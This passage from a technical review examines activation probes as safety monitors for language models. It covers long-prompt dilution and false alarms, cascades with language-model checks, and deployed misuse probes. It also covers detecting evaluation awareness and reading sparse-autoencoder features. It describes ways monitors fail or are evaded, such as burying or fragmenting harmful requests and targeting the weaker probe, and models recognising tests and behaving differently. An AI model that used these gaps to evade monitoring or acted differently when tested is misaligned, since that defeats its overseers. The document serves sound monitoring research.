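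Attention pooling can counter this by giving the request more weight, but the request's share of the total weight still falls as other tokens are added. Suppose the probe gives each request token four times the weight of an ordinary one. In the 1,000-token prompt, the 200 request tokens then get half of the total weight (800 out of 1,600). Among 900,000 tokens, they get less than 0.09%. To get half again, each request token would need about 4,500 times the weight of an ordinary one.

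A probe can learn weights that extreme because they are exponentials, so the gap in $q$ between request tokens and ordinary ones only has to grow from 1.4 to 8.4. Short training prompts don't require such a large gap. That would explain why the same attention design missed only 1.34% of long attacks after Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to its training data. It also had the lowest overall error of any probe, by a small margin. But the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the memory of the researchers' processors, and training became 22 times as expensive.

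### Why the maximum raises false alarms

The maximum doesn't suffer from dilution, as adding harmless text can never lower it. But every added token is another chance for a false alarm. If each token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of pushing the score over the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens triggers an alarm 0.1% of the time. For a prompt of 900,000 tokens the chance is

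$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{900{,}000} \approx 59\%.$$

To keep the false positive rate per prompt at 1%, the chance of a false alarm on each token would have to be about one in 90 million. On the same assumption, the 20-head probe's rate of 82.14% corresponds to only about two false alarms per million tokens.

Real false alarms are not independent. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that probes can rely so heavily on technical terms that harmless text containing them triggers an alarm. Such terms tend to cluster in certain documents, so some prompts would trigger many alarms and others none. The calculation still gives the right general picture. Having several heads adds to the problem, because each head's highest score tends to rise with prompt length and MultiMax adds these scores even when they come from unrelated tokens. A long prompt can therefore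 exceed the threshold even if no single passage looks suspicious.

Kramár and colleagues used the same threshold for prompts of every length. A monitor can measure a prompt's length, so it could apply a stricter threshold to longer prompts, but it would then miss weaker signals in them.

### What a rolling window gains and gives up

The rolling window limits both problems. Text outside the window can't dilute the request, and a single stray token's score is averaged with its neighbours' scores. With equal weights in a ten-token window, a stray token would need ten times the excess score to have the same effect as it would alone. The attention weights reduce this protection, since one token can still dominate its window. False alarms still accumulate over some 900,000 overlapping windows, though a window is less likely than a single token to trigger one.

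Kramár and colleagues selected this probe for their further experiments after seeing the test results, so its figures may slightly overstate its performance. The figures also depend on the threshold. In a version of the analysis that gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight, the same design missed 9.96% of long attacks and flagged 0.37% of harmless long prompts.

An automated search arrived at a similar solution. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions, tried about 2,500 probe designs, starting from an attention probe and moving to max pooling. The final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long prompts. However, the scores that guided the search included some long prompts, so these results are not a clean test of how well a design carries over from short prompts to long ones.

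Averaging over all tokens works better than a short window for some signals. McKenzie and colleagues' best probes averaged this way, and they found the maximum and the rolling window competitive on only one dataset, which consisted of medical texts. Their texts were much shorter than Google's prompts, and whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on nearly all of it, while a cyberattack request buried in a codebase takes up only a few sentences.

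Disturbances can also be local or spread out. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes on prompts with ordinary typing errors. When several kinds of error were combined, the share of positive cases caught by a probe at a single position fell by 12 percentage points, at a false positive rate of 1%. Pooling over many positions reduced the loss to half a point or less when the disturbance was in one place, but even attention and maximum pooling lost about 3.8 points when it was spread through the text.

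An attacker can also spread out the request itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that split a harmful question into fragments, hide them as the outputs of functions in a codebase, and ask the model to put them together. No ten-token window contains the whole request, but a probe could still detect it if the model's attention had combined the fragments at a later token, as in the locked-door example. The paper reports that such attacks often became detectable only after the model had begun to answer, so a monitor that reads only the prompt would often miss them.

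The Gemini tests include a milder case, in which conversations start innocently and become malicious over several turns. The rolling-window probe missed 26.25% of these conversations. Attention pooling over the whole conversation missed even more, 35.91%, so the window is probably not the main reason. A more likely reason is that the training data included only 41 such conversations.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

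A cascade is the kind of two-step check that McKenzie and colleagues proposed, with a probe on every prompt and a language model on the uncertain ones. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their cascade clears a prompt that scores below the lower one, flags a prompt that scores above the upper one, and sends anything in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose verdict is final. If the probe costs $C_1$ per prompt, the language model costs $C_2$, and a fraction $f$ of prompts goes to the language model, the average cost is

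$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2.$$

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, so the cascade's cost depends almost entirely on $f$. At its best setting, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues report $f$ for this setting as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. A cascade that cost a fiftieth as much as Flash still performed slightly better than Flash. The error bars overlap widely, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

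A weaker classifier can improve a stronger one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues saw the same effect and attribute it to the probe and the language model making different mistakes, so that the probe screens out some harmless prompts that the language model would have flagged. McKenzie and colleagues found that even a language model that did worse than the probe could improve the result when they sent it the cases closest to the median probe score and averaged the two scores.

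If pooling dilutes a harmful request until the prompt scores like ordinary code, the cascade clears the prompt without sending it to the language model, which then can't correct the mistake. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers might exploit this by targeting the weaker probe.

Dilution can affect the language model too. Flash-Lite missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones. *LongGuard* (2026) measured how much attention six language models used as safety filters gave to an unsafe passage when they reached a verdict. That attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the harmless text around the passage grew from 250 to 32,000 tokens. It did not fall when the added text repeated the unsafe passage, so the harmless text caused the drop, not the length itself.

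Better pooling also does little to help catch disguised requests. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attacks as stories, the rolling-window probe missed 42.46% of them, while Flash missed 20.65%.

### Misuse probes in late 2026

Google has deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed this deployment, but they don't say which probe Google chose, what threshold it set, or what happens to a flagged prompt.

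Anthropic has published more about how its system behaves on real traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe a cascade for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that looks for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe that combines activations from all layers monitors both the prompt and the reply. During training, its scores are averaged over 16 consecutive tokens so that one stray token can't get a whole conversation flagged. In use, the system keeps a moving average instead, which requires storing only one number. If the score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned language model also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two scores.

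Anthropic ran this cascade in a shadow deployment on live traffic during December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the language model, and the whole system refused 0.05% of queries. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to break it and found one serious vulnerability. These results don't establish how the probe would handle a million tokens, because the researchers truncated attacks to 20,000 tokens when they compared probe designs.

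OpenAI uses activation classifiers on its own models during research. SecurityWeek reported in August 2026 that they inspect every token a model produces and that the company escalates anomalies. The classifiers are meant to catch misbehaviour by the model rather than misuse by its users.

The most detailed recent evidence on long sessions comes from *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, by Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at the company Reflection AI. They trained a probe on one layer of the company's Beam model. Instead of pooling, the probe uses a small recurrent network that stores 128 numbers and updates them at every token. Unlike the Gemini probes, it was trained on long recorded agent sessions of up to 221,000 tokens. A language model had divided the sessions into passages and labelled each passage.

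In a matched comparison, probes trained with one label per session were slightly better at identifying harmful sessions than probes trained on labelled passages, but much worse at finding the harmful part. For harmful requests, their AUROC over false positive rates up to 10% was 0.641, against 0.900 for the probes trained on labelled passages. A monitor can therefore classify a session correctly without locating the harm, which is a problem if it is supposed to interrupt the model at the right moment.

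At a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the recurrent probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the longest of which ran to 1.02 million tokens. An attention-pooled probe flagged 1.62%. With 64 users at once, running the probe reduced the model's output by 4.8% when the two shared processors and by 0.6% when the probe had its own processor.

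The coding sessions test only for false alarms. In the detection tests, every probe, including this one, performed worse as more text came before the passage in question. Only 29 sessions had passages with more than 128,000 tokens before them, so it is uncertain how well the probe detects harm that far into a session.

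## Detecting evaluation awareness at different layers in six models

Google's misuse probes all read a single layer, halfway through the model. To find the best layer for detecting a signal, researchers fit the same kind of probe at every layer and compare the scores. This is called a layer sweep. The best layer for detecting evaluation awareness differs considerably between models.

A model is evaluation-aware if it represents that someone is testing it. Safety tests assume that a model behaves roughly as it would with real users, but a model that recognises the test may behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. A model might also recognise a test without saying so, and a monitor would then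 have to look at the activations to detect it.

### One probe at every layer

Heidari and colleagues started from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presents it as a real user's request and the other as an evaluation. At each layer $\ell$ they subtracted the last-token vector of the evaluation prompt $x_i^-$ from that of the deployment prompt $x_i^+$, averaged the 16 differences and scaled the result to length 1. A new prompt's score is its last-token vector $a_\ell(x)$ projected onto that direction:

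$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big(a_\ell(x_i^+) - a_\ell(x_i^-)\big), \qquad s_\ell(x) = a_\ell(x)\cdot\frac{v_\ell}{\|v_\ell\|}$$

A high score means the prompt looks like ordinary use. The six models were Gemma 4 31B, Nvidia's Nemotron3-49B, and two sizes each of Qwen3 and Olmo3. The probes had to distinguish 100 real user requests in the WildChat collection from 100 prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark. The researchers repeated this with ten different samples.

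Every model had at least one layer with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC also fell below 0.5 at several layers, especially in the Olmo models, which means that the probe tended to rank tests there as more like ordinary use than real requests. In five models, the probe on the last token's activations worked best partway up the model, but Heidari and colleagues describe the depth of those peaks as "middle-to-end" in one appendix and "early-to-middle" in another. The second description agrees better with *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which compared layers in 35 open models on a different dataset. In that study, the median best layer was 46% of the way up, and very few models peaked past the midpoint.

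In Nemotron, unlike the other models, the last token's score separated the two sets only in the first few layers, so Heidari and colleagues also averaged the score over all the prompt's tokens.

| AUROC in Nemotron3-49B | Earliest layers | Middle and late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | about 0.8 | about 0.5 |
| Average over all prompt tokens | about 0.55 to 0.6 | about 0.3 |

A developer who placed a last-token monitor halfway up Nemotron, a sensible choice for most of the 35 models, would have found nothing.

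The early signal probably reflects vocabulary or format rather than a judgement about being tested, because the model has done so little processing by then. Heidari and colleagues read activations at the last token after adding the chat template, the fixed text that marks whose turn it is. That token is normally the same in every prompt, so attention must have brought in whatever the probe reads there a few layers later.

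### What averaging recovers

An AUROC of 0.3 means that the MASK prompts mostly get the higher scores, which should indicate ordinary use. Heidari and colleagues call this a real separation with the sign reversed. The averaged activations do differ between the two sets, but using that difference for monitoring requires knowing in advance which side indicates a test.

When Heidari and colleagues set a threshold using WildChat requests and two other benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA, the probe's accuracy on MASK fell below chance. The probe had learned to classify prompts on one side of the threshold as tests, but the MASK prompts lay on the other side. A signal that changes sides between benchmarks is hard to interpret as a general representation of being tested. Averaging therefore recovers a difference between datasets in Nemotron's middle layers but does not produce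 a usable detector.

Heidari and colleagues don't settle on a cause, but suggest that Nemotron's later training may have spread the signal more widely across the prompt's tokens. That would explain why the signal is lost at the last token, but not why it reverses, since a signal that was only spread out should keep its sign when averaged.

Alternatively, the 16 pairs may give the wrong direction for Nemotron's higher layers. The pairs mention the evaluator explicitly, whereas a model has to recognise a MASK prompt as a test from its content. If Nemotron represents explicit mentions of an evaluator and inferred tests separately in those layers, a probe fitted to real benchmark prompts might still work on the last token. Heidari and colleagues didn't fit one, so the flat curve is evidence about only one direction.

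### Recognising a test or recognising a format

Benchmark prompts look different from ordinary requests, and a probe may detect only that difference in format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separated format from context by also using benchmark-style prompts from a deployment context and casual prompts from an evaluation context. At every layer, standard probes labelled more than 94% of the benchmark-style deployment prompts as evaluation. Probes trained on pairs in which format and context varied independently learned the context, also at every layer.

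Heidari and colleagues answer that their pairs match in style, length and topic, so the direction is unlikely to capture surface features. Matching the pairs controls what goes into the direction, but the direction could still respond to style, length or topic when applied to MASK and WildChat, which differ in all three.

As their other safeguard, they repeated the test with random directions and got AUROCs near 0.5. But the average would be near 0.5 even if every direction separated the datasets well, because each direction is as likely as its opposite and the two AUROCs add up to 1. Only the small spread around 0.5 suggests that an arbitrary direction separates the datasets poorly, and it doesn't show what the probe's own direction picks up.

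A stricter test is whether probes can predict the model's behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested whether activations could predict when a specially prepared model would emit a marker. The best of ten probes, which read a position just before the model starts to reason, had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Directions built from contrasting examples had medians of 0.45 to 0.56, and all of them scored below chance on WildChat. One of these directions had a median of 0.485 but reached 0.931 on one benchmark, so testing it on that benchmark alone would have made it look excellent.

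Heidari and colleagues also compared their probe with what the models wrote. They had GPT-5.4 grade responses to MASK from 0 to 3 for signs that the model believed it was under test. The rank correlation between grade and probe score stayed below 0.19 in every model and layer, mostly no better than for random directions. They conclude that the probe and the text track different things, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because so few responses scored above zero. If a fraction $p$ does, and all of these get the same grade, then even a probe that ranked every one of them first would reach a correlation of only

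$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)}.$$

That is 0.39 for Qwen3-8B, where 5.4% of responses scored above zero, so a good probe would have stood out. It is 0.07 for Nemotron, where only 0.17% of responses scored above zero, so even a good probe would have been hard to detect.

Steering gives mixed evidence on whether models use the direction. Pushing the activations towards the evaluation side raised the average grade by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Heidari and colleagues did not steer Nemotron. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found that adding a similar direction at a single layer barely changed the behaviour of three models, including Qwen3-8B, and suggests that an effective intervention has to cover several layers.

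### Choosing the best of 80 layers

In an earlier sweep, described in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B, which is from the model family that Nemotron descends from. They built a probe from each of six training datasets at each of 80 layers and averaged each probe's score over the tokens of a prompt. For each dataset, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on one test set, the part of the Situational Awareness Dataset that asks models to tell testing from deployment. The six selected probes had AUROCs of 0.642 to 0.829 on that same test set, and the best four came from layers 23 and 24. Averaging over tokens therefore worked about 30% of the way through the layers of a relative of Nemotron, though on different prompts.

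Those scores are probably somewhat too high. A measured AUROC is the true value plus a sampling error, and picking the highest of many favours layers whose error happened to be positive. If every layer were no better than chance (a true AUROC of 0.50) and the test set had 100 prompts of each kind, each measured AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.041, and the highest of 80 independent scores would average about 0.60. Neighbouring layers carry much of the same information, so 80 layers give fewer than 80 independent scores, but even the highest of ten would average about 0.56.

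Luck of this size can't explain a score of 0.829, but it matters more for the lowest of the best-layer scores, 0.642, because counting special characters in the prompt scored 0.598. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a random probe, which scored 0.517, but only at the layer they had already chosen. A fair control would have taken the best of 80 random probes as well.

Researchers can avoid the problem with held-out selection, in which they fit the probes on one set of examples, choose the layer on a second, and report the score on a third. The sampling error that favored the chosen layer then doesn't inflate the reported score. Nguyen and colleagues did part of this by applying their chosen layers and thresholds to other datasets. The probe trained on simple yes-or-no questions about being tested generalized best, and the others were less consistent. The deployment prompts that this probe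 mistook for tests often resembled benchmark mathematics problems, which again suggests that it was responding to format.

Heidari and colleagues also chose each model's best layer using its results on MASK, the test benchmark. They averaged over ten samples, so luck probably didn't inflate their figure of 0.7 by much. The greater risk is that a layer chosen on MASK won't work well on other benchmarks. They could have chosen the layer on the GSM8K and TruthfulQA prompts they used to set the threshold, then tested it on MASK.

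### What a probe adds to output confidence

Researchers can also test for a confound by removing it. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) predicts each activation vector from features of the prompt's format, subtracts the prediction, and probes what is left. A study from April 2026 runs a similar test for prediction errors, measuring what a probe in the middle of a model adds once the model's output confidence is known.

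The study measured errors by the loss, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. It controlled for two quantities: confidence, meaning the highest probability that the model gave to any next token, and the length of the activation vector. It trained linear probes to predict whether a token's loss was above or below the level expected from these two quantities. Its measure is a partial rank correlation. This is the correlation between probe score and loss that remains after removing from both whatever the controls predict. For a score $s$, a loss $y$ and a single control $c$,

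$$\rho_{sy\cdot c} = \frac{\rho_{sy} - \rho_{sc}\,\rho_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sc}^2)(1-\rho_{yc}^2)}}.$$

Suppose the probe's score and the loss correlate at 0.5, and each correlates at 0.7 with the model's uncertainty. The partial correlation between score and loss, controlling for uncertainty, is then $(0.5 - 0.49)/0.51$, or about 0.02, so the probe adds almost no information beyond the output.

Across 13 models in 6 families, the controls reduced the raw correlation by 57.7% on average. (The average over 14 models is 60.3%.) Controlling for confidence accounted for nearly all of the reduction. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289, and controlling for vector length alone left it unchanged.

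How much remains also depends on the controls. A third control is the entropy of the output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Adding it lowered the figure for Qwen 2.5 7B from 0.240 to 0.103, so some of the knowledge that had looked hidden was available in the output.

### Do architecture and training decide what remains?

The study argues that a model's architecture and training recipe determine how much signal remains for any monitor to read. Its best evidence comes from Pythia, a suite of models in eight sizes trained on the same data. Six sizes had partial correlations between 0.21 and 0.38. The 410M and 1.4B models, the only two with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, had 0.105 and 0.106, and a second 1.4B model, trained on a deduplicated version of the data, had 0.100. Probing other layers or using nonlinear probes did not raise these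 correlations much. But each probe read only one layer at a time, so the probes could have missed a signal that can be read only from several layers together.

Two low results out of eight are weak evidence. The study reports $p = 0.036$ because only one of the 28 possible pairs of models gives so large a gap. But the two lowest models always give the largest gap, so the test would be convincing only if someone had named that pair beforehand. A more useful measure is the chance that the two lowest models would share both their number of layers and their number of heads. Two of the 28 pairs do (the 2.8B and 6.9B models also match), so the chance is 1 in 14, or about 7%. The deduplicated run makes a fluke of training less likely, but it repeats an architecture already in the count. Learning rate and batch size also varied with model size.

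Whether a model counts as readable can depend on when its developer stopped training. The 1.4B model stood at 0.314 early in training, fell to 0.113, rose to 0.214 and ended at 0.106, while the 1B model dropped to 0.134 and ended at 0.246.

In other families, the number of layers and heads is not enough to explain how readable the signal is. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of each and the same vector length, yet their partial correlations are 0.313 and 0.093. The study attributes the difference to the training recipe, which is plausible, but "architecture and recipe" covers nearly everything that goes into making a model. With a few models per family, and only one from some, the data can't show which part matters. They do support the claim that models of similar size can differ about threefold in how readable this signal is, so a developer has to measure each one.

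The practical gain was small even in readable models. When the probe and the confidence score each flagged 20% of answers, the probe alone caught 10.9% to 13.4% of the errors in seven of nine combinations of model and task. But any two different rankings will flag some different cases, and on GPT-2's token predictions, a random ranking in place of the probe would have caught 13.0%. The study did not compute this baseline for the nine combinations.

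A low score for this signal is also weak evidence about how well other signals can be detected. In the closely related Llama 3 8B, Orgad and colleagues detected wrong arithmetic answers very well from activations at the answer token, though they did not control for confidence.

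## Recording 128 channels of a language model

The layer sweeps read whole activation vectors at different depths. A monitor can also read only part of a vector. In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) did this with GPT-2-medium, a small older model. They treated its activations like an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records part of the brain's activity through electrodes on the scalp.

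The model has 24 layers, or blocks, numbered from 0, and each block outputs 1,024 numbers per token. Ugail and Howard picked 32 of these outputs at random from each of blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10 and kept the same choice throughout. They recorded the chosen outputs for the newest token at each of 256 generation steps. This gave 128 of 24,576 channels, or 0.5% of the block outputs.

### Two measures from brain research

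Ugail and Howard rescaled each channel to the same mean and variance, then computed two measures. One was the Hurst exponent $H$, which describes how persistent a channel's fluctuations are. To estimate it, they took the running sum of the channel, cut it into windows of $s$ = 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens, removed the straight-line trend from each window, and measured the size $F(s)$ of what remained. $H$ is the exponent in $F(s) \propto s^H$. It is 0.5 for uncorrelated fluctuations and higher for persistent ones. They averaged $H$ over channels and converted the average into a score that is highest at $H = 0.7$, a value typical of waking brains.

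The other measure, metastability, describes how much the channels move in and out of step. They filtered each channel to keep cycles of about 7 to 20 tokens, extracted its phase $\theta_i(t)$, and computed

$$R(t) = \left|\frac{1}{128}\sum_{i=1}^{128} e^{i\theta_i(t)}\right|, \qquad M = \text{standard deviation of } R(t) \text{ over time}.$$

$R$ is 1 when all phases agree and close to 0 when they are scattered. The combined index $\Psi'$ is the average of the two scores after standardising each across all 75 recordings (15 per condition).

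| Condition | What changed | $H$ | $M$ | $\Psi'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Nothing; prompts ask for proofs, plans and explanations | 0.721 | 0.041 | 0.411 |
| Repetition | Prompts ask for one word or phrase over and over | 0.672 | 0.039 | −0.575 |
| Noisy sampling | Reasoning prompts, with much more random choice of tokens | 0.691 | 0.040 | −0.194 |
| Pruned heads | Reasoning prompts, 12 of 16 attention heads removed in blocks 20–23 | 0.722 | 0.039 | 0.167 |
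| Weight noise | Reasoning prompts, noise added to the weights of blocks 20–23 | 0.717 | 0.040 | 0.191 |

Ugail and Howard conclude that the index reliably distinguishes these regimes. After correcting for multiple comparisons, however, they report a significant difference between reasoning and only one other condition, noisy sampling. Their statistics are also inconsistent. They report $F = 3.75$ for the overall test, but their means and standard errors imply a value near 23. For reasoning against repetition they report $t = 2.48$, but the same figures imply about 7.9. The conditions may therefore differ more clearly than the tests suggest, but finding out which numbers are wrong would require the raw recordings.

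The metastability values are a bigger problem. If 128 channels had unrelated phases, the standard deviation of $R$ would be about $\sqrt{(1-\pi/4)/128} = 0.041$. The values for all five conditions are within 0.002 of that. Ugail and Howard interpret the value of 0.041 in the reasoning condition as a sign of flexible coordination, but channels with no coordination would produce about the same value. A simple control would be to shift each channel by a different random time and compute $M$ again.

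They also repeated the analysis with random halves and quarters of the channels, and the conditions mostly stayed in the same order. But they drew every subset from the same 128 channels, so this provides little evidence about the other 24,448. The results did depend on the choice of blocks. With blocks 1 and 4 alone, the model with pruned heads scored highest, at 0.444, compared with 0.196 for reasoning.

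### Damage above the recorded blocks

The two kinds of damage were in blocks 20 to 23, and the highest recorded block was 10. Attention uses only what earlier tokens left at the same layer, so damage in block 20 cannot affect block 10 directly, even at a later token. It can affect block 10 only by changing the next-token probabilities so that the model picks different tokens, which it then processes from the first block. If the intact and damaged models processed the same text, all 128 channels would have the same values in both.

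Ugail and Howard acknowledge that the damage affects the recording through altered text, and they suggest recording blocks 20 to 23 as well. Noisy sampling, which they don't mention in this connection, can also affect the recording only through the text, because sampling happens after the last block. In all five conditions, the same undamaged lower blocks were processing different texts, so the recording can't contain any information about the condition that isn't in the text.

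The data can support the claim that the lower half of GPT-2-medium has different temporal statistics on different kinds of text. They can't show how the damage affects computation in the damaged blocks. They also can't show that reasoning has its own dynamics, because, as Ugail and Howard point out, the texts differ in vocabulary and repetitiveness too. Running one fixed text through both models while recording the top blocks would measure the effect of the damage directly.

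### What 32 of 1,024 units can miss

Even if the recording had covered the right block, it would have read only 32 of 1,024 units. The amount of information lost would depend on how the signal and the noise are distributed among the units. Spacing, which matters so much for electrodes, is irrelevant here because the units of a language model have no positions in space.

Take two classes of text and assume normally distributed noise. Let $d$ be the distance between the class averages of a probe's score, in standard deviations. The AUROC is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt 2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every unit differs between the classes by the same small amount $\delta$ (also in standard deviations) and the noise is independent, the best probe averages the units, and with $n$ units

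$$d = \delta\sqrt{n}.$$

Reading 32 units instead of 1,024 divides the separation $d$ by $\sqrt{32}$, or about 5.7. If $d$ is 5 with all 1,024 units, the AUROC is 0.9998. With 32 units, $d$ drops to 0.88 and the AUROC to about 0.73.

If a single unit carries the whole signal, a random sample of 32 units misses it 97% of the time and captures all of it the other 3%. If 22 units each carry the whole signal, the sample misses all of them about half the time.

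Correlated noise changes the result a great deal. If every pair of units has noise correlation $\rho$, the same average gives

$$d = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/n}}.$$

The $\rho$ under the root doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, because averaging can't remove noise that all the units share.

| Signal and noise | AUROC, all 1,024 units | AUROC, 32 random units |
|---|---|---|
| Even signal, independent noise | 0.9998 | 0.73 |
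| Same signal per unit, noise correlation 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Signal in one unit | 0.9998 | 0.5 in 97% of choices, 0.9998 in the rest |

With a correlation of only 0.1, the full recording is hardly better than the sample. But shared noise can also make sampling lose more information. Suppose one unit carries signal plus noise and another carries only the same noise. Subtracting the second from the first gives the signal exactly, but a random sample of 32 units includes both only about one time in a thousand.

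Experiments on trained networks suggest that units carry much of the same information. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) found that almost any large enough random subset of a layer's units works about equally well for many tasks. In the image classifiers studied in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), once a random subset of the final layer was large enough, its error fell with the square root of its size, so quadrupling the number of units halved the error. These results are encouraging for random sampling, but mostly for information that the network uses widely. A rare safety-relevant signal could easily be concentrated in fewer units.

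### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope each one corresponds to a single recognisable concept.

If that works, a signal spread over a thousand units is concentrated in a few features. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) found this pattern for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A probe on raw activations had many small weights and no large ones, while a probe on features relied on only a handful of them. The feature probe was less accurate. Using features also doesn't reduce how much has to be recorded, because computing even one feature normally requires the whole activation vector.

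Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested probes on sparse autoencoder features from a version of ChatGPT-4o. Their dictionary had about 512,000 features, of which 64 were active on an average token. They took each feature's maximum over the text and kept the 1,000 features that differed most between the classes. These probes generally detected harassment, violence and wrong answers better than probes on the last token's raw activations did. With plenty of training data, ten features were enough for a competitive result on harassment.

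The feature probe also uses every token instead of one, so the comparison with the raw probe changes two things at once. Taking the maximum over tokens helped the feature probes but made the raw probes worse. This is plausible because a high feature value should mean that the feature's concept appeared somewhere in the text, whereas a raw unit takes part in many concepts. On film reviews, where Tillman and Mossing suspect that the last token holds most of the signal, the max-pooled features did worse than the raw probe when training data was scarce. A variant that used the autoencoder's features at the last token was competitive again.

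A fairer baseline would pool the raw activations with attention. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that the apparent advantage of pooled features in experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues shrank once they included this baseline. Tillman and Mossing also found that probes on features did worse than probes on raw activations in two of four tests of transfer between languages or between single messages and conversations.

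Choosing features is harder when there are few examples of the behaviour to detect. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained linear, attention and feature probes to detect spam and dishonest answers. With 1 to 10 positive examples, adding many negative ones (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 and 0.055 respectively over balanced training. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. Their feature probes kept the 1,024 features with the largest difference between class averages, so with one positive example the ranking depends heavily on a single text. For spam, they also tried a dictionary of 262,000 features instead of 16,384. The larger dictionary did worse, but it had fewer active features per token, so its size may not be the reason.

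The cleanest comparison between probes on raw activations and probes on features comes from robotics. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Both kinds of probe predicted whether an attempt at a task would fail, using the same layer and the same 40-step average. The AUROC was 0.80 for raw activations and 0.81 for features. Counting only the steps at which the robot could still recover, it was 0.65 and 0.71, but that comparison used 25 failures and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

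Features can also lose information. In the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), where the true features are known, probes on the raw activations reached an F1 score of 0.974, and the best sparse autoencoder about 0.88. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases caught.)

The usual quality score for a sparse autoencoder can hide such losses. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction held 97% of the variance in GPT-2's activations and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B's. Their autoencoders for the Qwen model explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained, and this figure ranged from 12 to 33% across the models they tested. If a safety signal lies in the unexplained part, a feature probe could miss it despite the high score. In the five models most affected,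 about 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match when Delisle and Tan retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. A developer who retrains the autoencoder should therefore expect to retrain the monitor too.

### Attention heads and feedforward states

A monitor can also read what one component adds to the residual stream. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* compared component outputs with the residual stream for detecting requests about biological and chemical weapons. The best component beat the residual stream by 1.5 to 12 percentage points on a version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates. Feedforward outputs were best for chemistry in all three models and for biology in Qwen3, but attention outputs were best for biology in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

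Results for individual attention heads vary even more. In *HalluTracer* (2026), a truthfulness probe on one selected head and a probe on the residual stream differed by at most 0.005 AUROC on two datasets. By contrast, *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) measured how faithfully activations represent demographic identities, and for combinations of religion and political party the score was 0.26 in the residual stream and 0.60 in the best head. Choosing the best of many heads inflates such scores, but after a correction for this, heads still beat the residual stream for five of six kinds of identity. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), the best head beat the residual stream in every model, but the paper attributes at least some of these wins to noise, since the best head was chosen from hundreds.

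Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, recorded the expanded state inside the feedforward network. They covered part of the robot's camera image with a black rectangle and trained linear probes to identify the steps just before a failure. The AUROC was 0.952 at layer 8, 0.801 at layer 10 and 0.972 at layer 16. The dip at layer 10 is less surprising than it would be in the residual stream, because each layer computes its feedforward state afresh instead of adding to the one below. They recorded only three of 32 layers, so another layer may give a higher AUROC.

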